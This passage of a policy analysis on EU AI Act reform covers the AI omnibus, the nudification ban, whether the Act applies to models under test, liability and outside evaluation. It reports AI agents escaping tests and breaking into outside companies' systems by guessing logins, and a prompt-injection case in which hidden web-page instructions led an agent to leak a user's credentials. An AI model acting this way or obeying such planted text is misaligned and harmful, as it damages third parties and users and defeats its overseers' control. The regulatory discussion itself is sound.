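| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | 169 |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the agreed text | 209 |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it | 222 |
| 8 July 2026 | The presidents of both institutions sign it | 231 |
| 27 July 2026 | The law enters into force | 250 |

The trilogues took six weeks. Legal checks, translation, the final votes and publication took almost twice as long, and a future bill could hardly skip those steps.

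The negotiators had to finish before 2 August 2026, when the main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. If the bill had failed, companies would have faced those duties even though the standards they needed to comply were not ready. The law postponing the duties entered into force six days before the deadline. Negotiators of a bill on systemic-risk models would not be under this pressure, because the Article 55 duties already apply and companies have a code of practice to follow.

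The advisory bodies had little time to influence the result. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, adopted its opinion on 18 March, the day the parliamentary committees voted. The Committee of the Regions adopted its opinion on 7 May, the day the negotiators reached their deal.

A bill that only changes dates can pass even faster. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone some of the EU's sustainability reporting rules while legislators argued about their content. Parliament used its urgent procedure, and the law was in force by mid-April. If a later omnibus proposed to loosen the systemic-risk duties, a separate bill could suspend them during the negotiations. But suspending duties that companies already follow would be harder to justify than postponing duties that have not started.

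The law changed almost nothing in Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. Outside that chapter, it gave the AI Office supervision of most AI systems that companies build on their own models, and it let model providers process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias.

### How the bill grew

The Commission had called its amendments technical. Its proposal changed the AI Act and a regulation on civil aviation, as Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains. Legislators added the machinery regulation and rewrote several of the Commission's ideas:

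| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the main high-risk duties | Depends on when standards or other tools are ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028 | The two deadlines become fixed starting dates |
| AI literacy | Companies lose their duty to train staff; the Commission and governments promote training instead | Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy |
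| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Wider permission, with safeguards | Wider permission, but only where strictly necessary |
| Nudification and child sexual abuse material | Nothing | A new ban |
| AI in machinery | Stays directly under the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Requirements come through the machinery regulation |

Legislators can remove much of what a proposal was meant to achieve, as the literacy change shows. The Commission expected its amendments to save up to EUR 429.5 million a year in administrative costs, more than half of it from dropping companies' literacy duty. Legislators kept a softer duty, so the savings are probably smaller. In November 2026 Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for simplification, complained that governments call for simpler laws and then weaken the bills that would deliver them. He warned that some bills could end up simplifying far less than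 the Commission had proposed, according to mitk.am's *Հանձնաժողովը դիմում է արհեստական բանականությանը՝ ավելի լավ օրենքներ գրելու համար* (2026).

The machinery change was a success for industry. On 12 March 2026, several business groups wrote to Parliament and the Council, arguing that sectors with their own product safety laws should have their AI requirements set in those laws. Legislators agreed for machinery, but for other regulated products they gave the Commission a narrower power to remove overlaps.

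An omnibus can also add restrictions, as the nudification ban shows. Around the New Year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Legislators were already considering the AI omnibus, so the Parliament and the Council each added a ban to their negotiating positions. If the scandal had happened a year earlier, they would have needed the Commission to propose a separate bill.

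The ban covers more than apps that advertise the service. Providers also may not put a system on the market without reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such material. The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards in the recitals, including cleaning the training data and training a system to refuse requests. A company would often have to do that work on the underlying model. The bill therefore gave some model developers new safety work, even though it left the model rules almost unchanged.

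### What limits an amendment?

Parliament's rules of procedure exclude amendments that do not directly relate to the text they seek to change. The committee chair applies this test in committee, and Parliament's president applies it in plenary. The rule would block an amendment on fishing quotas to an AI bill, but it is much less useful for blocking amendments on one part of the AI Act to a bill on another part.

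The nudification ban shows this, because the Commission had not proposed any change to the list of prohibited practices. The recitals connect the ban to the rest of the omnibus on the ground that it would clarify what providers and deployers have to do, "thereby addressing implementation challenges". Almost any amendment to Article 55 could meet that standard. A member could say that an amendment made the duty clearer whether it specified how much external testing a provider must do or removed external testing.

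The legal basis also limits what an omnibus could change. The AI Act and the omnibus both rest mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which covers measures to improve the single market. Common rules on selling AI models fit this basis well, but a duty meant only to protect national defence would not. Amendments must also be proportionate and respect fundamental rights, though that leaves legislators plenty of room to tighten or loosen the duties on systemic-risk models.

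The bargaining is a bigger obstacle to amendments. Each addition needs support in both Parliament and the Council, and the Commission can insist on unanimity in the Council or, in extreme cases, withdraw the bill. The nudification ban survived because both institutions wanted it and hardly anyone would defend the practice in public. An amendment to the compute threshold would have opponents from the start.

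### Why both sides have reasons to be careful

If a bill raised the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, companies with models just above the present threshold would want it to pass. But after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Parliament might add safety duties for models that developers test or use internally before release. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably stay above the higher threshold, so they would get the new duties and no relief. They might prefer no bill, while the smaller developers still wanted one.

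People who want stricter rules face a similar problem. If they asked for a bill to cover testing before release, governments might agree only in return for weaker evaluation duties. Many campaign groups were already worried about this in 2025. Shortly before the Commission published the omnibus, civil society groups and trade unions called for an immediate halt to "any attempts to reopen" the AI Act and other digital laws. Niestadt also warned that simplification could upset the fragile balance legislators had reached in the original negotiations.

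Groups with enough votes to block the final deal can limit their losses, because the existing law stays in force if a bill fails. But they can use that power freely only if they can tolerate the existing law. In 2026 companies needed the delay to the high-risk duties, so they had little reason to fight the whole bill over the nudification ban. If a future bill contained something one side urgently needed, the other side could demand large concessions in return.

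This gives the Commission a reason to keep any proposal narrow, though the final law could still be broader. It also makes a delegated act attractive to anyone who only wants to change the threshold, because Parliament and the Council can't add anything to it.

### The slower omnibus on data and privacy

The Commission's other digital omnibus of November 2025, on data, privacy and cybersecurity, is much larger than the one on AI. Its full title lists seven laws to amend and four to repeal (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025). The seven include the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive on confidential communications, and the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products.

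The Council agreed its position on this bill in October 2026, about eleven months after the proposal, compared with less than four months for the AI omnibus. By early November the AI part of the digital package was in force, but the institutions had not reached a political agreement on the data part, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026). The institutions had aimed to finish the AI bill in June 2026 and the other omnibus packages proposed in 2025 by the end of the year.

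The data bill is slow partly because it is large. It is also more contested, since privacy is a fundamental right under EU law. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, that industry found the wider simplification drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

Even if trilogues on the data bill had started at the start of November 2026 and gone as quickly as those on the AI bill, the law would not enter into force until about March 2027, almost sixteen months after the proposal. That is twice as long as the AI omnibus took.

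A bill on the systemic-risk duties would probably fall between the two. It might change only a few articles, which would help. But it would have no deadline like the August 2026 one, and the disagreements would be about what the duties are rather than when they start. If it took sixteen months, the Commission would have to propose it by December 2027 for Parliament to finish before its last session in April 2029. The first reports on the AI Office and the Act's governance are due in August 2028, eight months after the bill would have to be proposed.

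### What could come out of the digital fitness check?

A future bill could also result from the digital fitness check, which the Commission launched on 19 November 2025 as the second stage of its simplification plan. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation in inquiry on Digital Fitness Check* (2026) describes the next stage as a closer assessment of how the laws interact and whether they use legal terms consistently.

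The Commission asked companies and others to report conflicting rules and concepts, particularly in data, online services and cybersecurity (Agence Europe, *European Commission seeking views on how to further streamline its digital*, 2025). General-purpose models were not among these priorities, although the exercise covers the whole digital rulebook. The consultation closed on 11 March 2026.

The tech industry used it to make a broad case against EU regulation. The lobby group CCIA Europe (2026) made 18 recommendations on subjects including data, privacy, AI and online platforms. It wanted the EU to remove duplicate rules, make individual laws easier to comply with, settle direct conflicts between laws and improve how it makes new ones. Meta (2026) argued that regulation was a primary cause of Europe's digital decline, citing a fall in Europe's share of the world's technology, media and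 telecoms market value from 30% in 2000 to 7%. Most of that period came before both the GDPR and the AI Act, so the figure is weak evidence of the model rules' effect.

These arguments are mostly about the total burden, so they support changes to Chapter V where its duties overlap with those in another law. Incident reporting is a plausible example. The data omnibus would create a single entry point for reports that companies now send to different authorities under different laws. A company that trains models and runs its own data centres may have to report the same cyberattack twice, once under the EU's cybersecurity rules and once to the AI Office. A later bill could let it file a single report, which would save work without weakening the duty as long as the AI Office still received all the information it needs.

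A fitness check might find that the AI Act uses "provider" or "serious incident" differently from other laws, but that would not help decide whether to keep the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because it would not show which models are dangerous. The Commission could still propose a new threshold in the same package, but it would need other evidence for the number.

Some observers doubt that a list of overlaps will be enough. Henning Vöpel, director of the Centre for European Policy, the German think tank that published the *EU Digital Fitness Check*, says the EU has added digital rules faster than it has made them coherent. He considers this a more fundamental problem than any single law, which suggests that another set of small amendments would not solve it.

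The fitness check had not produced a bill by the autumn of 2026. In July the European Commission (2026) said it was still preparing the check. That autumn Henna Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, sent Parliament and the Council her annual progress report. It covers August 2025 to July 2026 and presents the two omnibus proposals as a clear path for developing responsible AI. She also promises a "deep cleaning" of digital legislation, both general and sector-specific. The European Commission's announcement, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, mentions neither results from the fitness check nor plans to amend Chapter V.

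The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, is similarly vague. It promises to look for ways to simplify regulation in transport, housing and "digital areas", but doesn't name the digital laws. It also announces a review of the EU's digital targets and a "broader digital transformation package". Its specific plans for AI are mostly about industry: a blueprint for using AI in five sectors, and support for chips, data, computing power and investment.

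The programme treats AI as a risk as well as an economic opportunity. Its opening page lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the year's shocks, along with Russian attacks and wildfires. The Commission could therefore use the programme to justify either a simpler AI Act or a stricter one.

The Commission can still propose a bill in 2027 that is missing from its programme. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the Commission could add initiatives if necessary, and Dombrovskis named digital markets among the year's simplification priorities, according to Ekonomist's *AB'nin 2027 öncelikleri rekabetçilik ve enerji fiyatları olacak* (2026). However, the Commission planned only 23 new initiatives and asked legislators to concentrate on the bills they already had. A second AI omnibus would compete for legislators' time with the unfinished omnibus on data.

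### Criticism of law-making by omnibus

The most serious criticism is that the Commission proposes important changes without properly studying their effects. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus on AI, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". Instead, it published a staff working document with estimates of the savings. The Commission's own guidelines require an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have major effects or when the Commission has a choice between policy options.

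That document covers only part of what an impact assessment would. Legislators can learn from it how much a company might save if it no longer had to train its staff, but they also need to know what harm the training prevents. Parliament had asked in September 2025 for an impact assessment with every legislative proposal. Niestadt described the consultations on the bill as quite brief. The European consumer organisation BEUC said that the digital omnibus proposals went far beyond targeted changes.

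The Digital Omnibus on AI was not unusual in this respect. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counted 18 new legislative initiatives in the Commission's 2025 programme and found that only nine were due to have an impact assessment. Eleven of the 18 had a strong simplification element.

In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that procedural failings in the Commission's preparation of three other sets of proposals together amounted to maladministration. The proposals concerned companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission had claimed urgency to skip parts of its normal procedure without justifying this well enough. For the sustainability omnibus, it had given its own departments about 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft, instead of the normal minimum of ten working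 days.

The Commission replied that its guidelines allow exceptions and that it had to act quickly to help European companies. This argument has some merit, because a full impact assessment can take a year or more and the AI omnibus would have been useless if it had arrived after August 2026. But the Commission had known for some time that the standards were late, so its own delay caused part of the urgency. In non-binding recommendations, the Ombudsman asked it to define urgency more clearly and to record its reasons for any exception. In its 2027 work programme, the Commission promises that new initiatives will follow a "revamped better regulation framework", which should make laws clearer and more flexible, but critics will judge the framework by how often the Commission still makes exceptions.

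The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the omnibus from the opposite direction. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. On this view, the rushed procedure did not produce the simplification that was supposed to justify it.

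The Court of Justice would probably not overturn a new law only because it lacked an impact assessment. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (C-482/17, December 2019), the Court upheld stricter EU gun rules that the Commission had proposed without one. It held that legislators can rely on other information if that information is enough to judge whether the measure is proportionate.

The Commission would find it hard to call a change to the systemic-risk rules merely technical. Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are different policy options, and deleting an evaluation duty could have major effects. A proper assessment would have to estimate how many providers each option covers, what they spend on compliance and how much risk their testing removes. The reduction in risk would be the hardest to estimate because there has been so little enforcement.

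## Who wants the model rules loosened or tightened, and how strong are their arguments?

Most public criticism of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems. The known demands to loosen the rules on general-purpose models are mainly about their start date, the code of practice and the compute threshold. Demands to tighten them became louder and more specific after the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little human help.)

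| Demand | Who has made it | What it would change | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model duties for two years | More than 40 European companies, in July 2025 | The start dates in Article 113 | A new law |
| Drop or soften the code of practice | The US government and Meta, in 2025 | How companies carry out Articles 53 and 55 in practice | A revision of the code |
| Raise the compute threshold | The lobby group CCIA, among others | Article 51(2) | A delegated act |
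| Oversee models that companies test or use internally | Scientific advisers, and members of Parliament who see a gap | Articles 2(8) and 3(63) | A new law, though guidelines could settle part of it |
| Make AI companies liable for harm | Socialist and Green members of Parliament, and Axel Voss | Nothing in the AI Act; it needs a separate law | A Commission proposal |
| Require outside tests before release | Voss | Article 55(1)(a), or an international treaty | A new law or a treaty |
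| Check what companies declare | Three campaign groups, in November 2026 | Nothing; Articles 91 and 92 already give the powers | More staff and money |
| Give companies that build agents duties against misuse | Researchers who study agents | The rules on AI systems, outside Chapter V | A new law or technical standards |

### Most critics have a different target

Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report did much to start the simplification campaign, said in a September 2025 speech that the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified model developers' responsibilities. He asked for a pause only in the high-risk rules.

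The same distinction matters for the business campaign of spring 2026. The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* reports that bosses from ASML, Airbus, Nokia, SAP, Siemens, Mistral and other companies warned that Europe could regulate itself out of the global AI race. The deal that followed postponed the high-risk duties. Raposo's complaint that the omnibus simplified too little is also about high-risk systems. In *Parliament deadlock leaves EU chat-scanning extension in doubt*, Digital Watch expects further changes to come up in the digital fitness check, but those concern industrial AI, such as software in machines.

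A concession on one set of rules may still encourage demands on another. *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, by the French AI safety group CeSIA, calls the delay a dangerous precedent and points out that the Commission could have written temporary common specifications under Article 41 instead of blaming late standards. That criticism is fair, but the delay is a weaker precedent for the model rules, which already apply. Developers have also had a code of practice since July 2025, so nobody can say that the technical details are missing.

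### What the model developers objected to

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, made the broadest demand aimed at the model rules. In an open letter, they asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the model duties due to start that August. They had a point about timing, because the Act required the code of practice to be ready by 2 May, but it appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the model duties began.

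The Commission refused to pause the rules, and the duties started on time. Most of the large developers have since signed the code, so the argument about late guidance mostly no longer applies. Anyone who wanted a pause now would have to explain why companies should stop tests they already run.

The code itself drew more specific objections. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the draft, Bloomberg reported. When Meta refused to sign the final version in July, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned about departures from EU copyright law and requirements that could expose trade secrets.

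Kaplan's argument has some basis, since the code asks for independent evaluators and Article 55 doesn't mention them. But a company can decline to sign the code and show compliance by other means, as Meta has to. If the code goes too far, the remedy is to revise it, so the complaint gives legislators little reason to change Article 55. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so at least one developer found the measures against systemic risk easier to accept than the rest.

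The remaining argument is about competitiveness. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who co-led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, said in October 2026 that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. She was arguing against new duties and did not ask for the removal of existing ones. Her argument is a rather weak case for loosening Article 55, because Mistral is the only EU developer anywhere near the compute threshold, and its American and Chinese rivals have the same duties when they offer their models in Europe. The duties could slow the release of foreign models in the EU, which would hurt European firms that build on them, but someone would need to measure that harm.

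### Does the Act apply to a model under test?

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all disclosed that their models had reached real systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that one of Google's Gemini models found information online, guessed login details and got into the systems of three companies, which it treated as part of the exercise.

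Four members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, responded that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejected this, saying the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Both statements appear in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October AFP report carried by The New Indian Express. The New York Times had also reported that the Act generally exempts testing before release.

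The clearest sentence in the law supports the members. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on AI models before they reach the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Read literally, that definition means an unreleased model isn't yet a general-purpose AI model, so Chapter V doesn't apply to it.

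The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data and check whether the system complies with the Act. An accidental escape from a closed test hardly fits that definition, even if the agent then breaks into a real company. Article 2(8) also does not contain Regnier's condition that the exemption ends once a provider loses control.

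The Commission can point to other provisions that would make little sense if every duty began on the day of release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks from developing a model, as well as from releasing and using it. Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission before training ends. In Recital 114, legislators expected providers to evaluate models before first placing them on the market and to take measures along a model's entire lifecycle.

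In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of data. Anything the same provider later does to develop the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. The Commission gave Soares the same answer in September 2026, saying that the duties apply until the model's "retirement", but its guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice.

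The code of practice is more explicit. Its signatories promise to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. They run lighter tests at set points along the way and a full assessment before putting the model on the market. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that a model was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaking the Act, so the argument still depends on Article 2(8).

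The answer depends on the model's status when the test goes wrong:

- A model already on the EU market: the exemption covers only testing before that point, so the duties apply. On the Commission's reading, this includes a new version built from the same pre-training run.
- A new model that the company plans to release in the EU: this is the disputed case, because Article 2(8) suggests an exemption and Article 55 suggests a duty. After the release, the Commission could at least ask how the provider had dealt with risks during development.
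- A model that stays inside the company: the duties are least likely to apply. Recital 97 excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

One company can face more than one of these situations at once. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

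The members' public claim is too broad, because a released model remains covered by the Act even when its developer runs another test. But the Commission is too confident in its public statement about new and internal models. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree on how the AI Office can use its powers before a developer has finished testing a model. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

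#### Powers that assume a product

Some of the Commission's powers are also poorly suited to unreleased models. A company can't recall a model it has never released, for instance. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin adds that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using another. He wants regulators to spell out which mitigation measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. The Commission could do some of this in guidelines, at least for models the Act clearly covers.

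An earlier incident weakens the case that the wording of the law is the main problem. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the AI Act required. The Commission therefore believed the duty applied, and OpenAI had signed a code with reporting deadlines. A clearer Article 2 would have removed one possible excuse for not reporting, but it would not have made OpenAI send a report.

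The Commission may also have to wait for a new incident before a court tests its reading. The RubyGems incident in May and the attack on Hugging Face in July both happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. A company could challenge a fine for conduct before that date, although its position might be different if it still had not reported the incident afterwards.

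#### What an amendment could look like

Legislators had good reason to exempt research, because without the exemption a university or start-up might need a compliance file for every experiment. They could keep the exemption for nearly everyone and limit it for developers whose models exceed, or are about to exceed, the compute threshold. While testing an unfinished model, these developers might only have to secure the test environment, monitor their agents and report any breach, rather than comply with all of Chapter V.

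The summer's incidents support a narrow change like this quite well. An agent can attack an outside company during a test, before any customer has access to it, whereas in 2024 legislators could reasonably assume that most of the danger began with customer access. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that scientific advisers have also called for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use. The incidents are much weaker evidence for stricter rules on models already on the market, because the existing duties have barely been enforced.

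### Who pays for the damage?

Benifei supports a separate law on liability, meaning the duty to compensate people for harm, because a company hacked by a provider's agents gets nothing when the Commission fines that provider. Such a law would leave Articles 51 to 55 unchanged but give developers another reason to be careful.

The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022 required claimants to show that they had suffered damage and that somebody was at fault, so developers were not automatically responsible. It helped claimants by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If a claimant proved certain kinds of fault, the court could also presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

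The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive two months before ChatGPT's release, and the proposal concerned AI systems. In July 2024 the Commission sent Parliament a version adapted to the AI Act's wording, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. That September, a study for Parliament recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI. A later study went further and called for strict liability, under which a claimant need not prove fault, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. Its recommendation covered only high-risk systems, so legislators would have to extend it to reach model developers.

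None of this became law. In 2025, after the Commission announced the withdrawal, Voss and Benifei asked it to include an updated directive in the next digital simplification package (Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*). That November's package did not include one. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee also rejected a proposal to sue the Commission over the withdrawal (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

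#### The debate of October 2026

Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026. The official topic was strengthening the global governance of AI, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026), a note by Parliament's research service, EPRS, but much of the debate was about the withdrawn liability directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. She said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and its maker has to pay for the damage (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

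Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. She said the Greens and Socialists seemed to live on a different planet. Not every Socialist speaker asked for a new law. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian member, said the EU had a good framework and that "now is the time to put it into practice" (Fakti.bg's *Christian Vigenin*).

Commissioner Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He also pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, which cover some aspects of liability, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

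#### What the existing law leaves out

The revised Product Liability Directive gives some victims a serious route to compensation. It covers software, does not require proof of fault, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured at home by a defective AI product may have a much easier case than before.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service. Gori also told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will. He asked whether it is enough for a company whose agent escapes to say that it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

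A hacked company therefore has to rely mainly on national law, which differs between countries. Voss defended the old directive by saying that the EU has 27 different liability laws and could perhaps combine them (Stieffatre, in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). He denied that this would create an administrative problem for companies, and he has a point, since liability rules don't require regular reports or registrations. But they could raise the cost of insurance and lawsuits, and Voss himself was willing to drop the directive if it added no value.

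The known incidents only partly support reviving the 2022 text. Its main benefit was to help claimants prove what had caused their loss, but in these incidents the developers themselves disclosed that their models had got into outside systems. A claimant would more likely struggle to prove that the developer had been careless, or that the law covered the kind of loss the claimant suffered. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing and development comes closer to addressing these problems. A new law could, for instance, make a developer pay for damage when its model leaves a test environment, even if the claimant cannot prove carelessness.

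Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Support from a developer makes it harder to dismiss liability as hostile to innovation. But Altman's version would be narrow, and large companies can afford damages and insurance more easily than small ones.

#### After the developer has sold the model

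Responsibility is less clear when another company turns the model into an agent and a customer then uses it. Pandit says that if such an agent hacks a website, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) find a similar gap in the AI Act's duties. Only model providers must address the risk that people misuse AI for cyberattacks, while companies that build agents have more general cybersecurity duties.

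In one example, an attacker hid instructions in a web page. An agent read the page for its user, followed the instructions and sent the user's login details to the attacker. The Act names some familiar attacks that certain AI systems must resist, such as tampering with training data, but not this one. Chapter V is only part of the remedy, because the company that builds an agent decides which tools and passwords it gets and so can prevent some attacks that the model's developer can't. Stricter duties for agent builders might take some pressure off model providers.

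### Outside tests and providers' own word

Providers can use their own staff to run the tests that Article 55 requires. Under the code of practice, signatories also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The two main exceptions are when the model is about as safe as one already assessed, and when the signatory searched early but found no suitable evaluator.

Voss wants to make outside testing compulsory. In the October debate he proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory tests before AI systems enter the market, notification of incidents and liability requirements. A treaty would take years and would have little effect unless the United States and China joined. The EU could add a similar requirement to Article 55 on its own, as long as it applied to everyone who offers such models in Europe.

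The case for independent tests is strong in principle, because a developer has an interest in passing its own test and releasing the model on time. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has warned that competition is so intense that companies may release products without enough testing. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, she also said that advanced models are getting harder to evaluate and that evaluating them takes talent, expertise and enough time.

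Her second point is the practical problem with a mandatory rule. If few people can do the work properly, compulsory tests could delay releases or become a formality. The provider would also normally choose and pay the evaluator, so the evaluator would not be fully independent. Voluntary arrangements might show how well outside evaluation works. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI said it would do the same.

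The Commission has already begun to push companies towards external evaluations without changing the law. Virkkunen said it sent them guidance on how to carry one out along with its requests for information, which went to about ten companies on safety and about 20 on copyright. The guidance isn't binding, but a provider that ignores it will have to explain why its own method is as good.

This resembles an earlier fight over the code. In March 2025 Benifei and Artigas (2025), who negotiated the AI Act for Parliament and the Council, signed a letter urging Virkkunen to reject any code that did not protect society against systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. They wanted more risks on the list that providers must assess. The final code names only four risks that every signatory must examine, including loss of control and cyber offence. Providers consider others,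 such as risks to fundamental rights, when they look for further systemic risks. People who think this is too weak can seek a stricter code without reopening the Act.

#### Checking the numbers

In November 2026 three groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, where EU heads of state and government meet. Two members of Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. The signatories asked for full enforcement of the existing rules, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

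This demand is well founded. Developers calculate their own training compute, so one close to the threshold can choose favourable assumptions, and outsiders rarely have the data to check them. Safety tests raise the same problem. If a company reports that its model failed to produce a working cyberattack, officials need to know how many attempts it allowed, which tools the model had and how hard the testers tried.

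Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information, and its request must warn of possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. But the threat of a fine deters false answers only if someone might detect them.

The obstacles are staffing and access to models. The AI Office has around 125 staff, and only some of them evaluate models. The EU also had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, following US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. A new article in the AI Act would not solve that problem, because the EU can't override American export controls. The EU could bar a company from selling a model in Europe until officials had tested it, but then European users would have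 to wait as well.

### The Commission's answer

The Commission says that the law is adequate. Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose". Jahangir notes that Virkkunen repeatedly said at an AI summit in Dublin in October 2026 that the Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. But the New York Times reported that autumn that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate further, so a new proposal is not ruled out.

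The Commission has sensible reasons to wait. Its enforcement powers are new, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to its inquiries should show whether the problem lies in the law, the companies' conduct or the Commission's own capacity. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls these inquiries the Act's first enforcement test. The Commission has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which could affect any later change to the evaluation duty.

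The Commission may also have a tactical reason to rely on its broad reading of Article 2 while it has open questions to the companies. If it proposed to extend the article to testing, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the old text did not cover testing. The Commission could call the amendment a clarification, but it would still have made its own case harder.

The Commission is putting much of its effort into international rules. Virkkunen has raised the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and von der Leyen wants to talk to the leading developers about how to "pace" the technology. In November, Parliament backed the international approach in a resolution calling for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). EU leaders plan to return to AI on 5 February 2027 (The Brussels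 Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*). An international agreement could add to the pressure for a new EU law, but it would not amend the AI Act by itself.

The critics' most persuasive complaint is about enforcement. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office can already obtain access to models, order mitigation and restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market, but that it needs political backing, money and expertise. Voss, from the centre-right, has also criticised how the Commission enforces the Act. The powers Benifei listed apply to models on the market, so his account is consistent with his warning about gaps in the rules on testing.

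Political backing may be the hardest of these to secure. The EU official who spoke to AFP admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. A stricter Article 55 would not change that dependence.

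## Which majorities in the European Parliament would decide?

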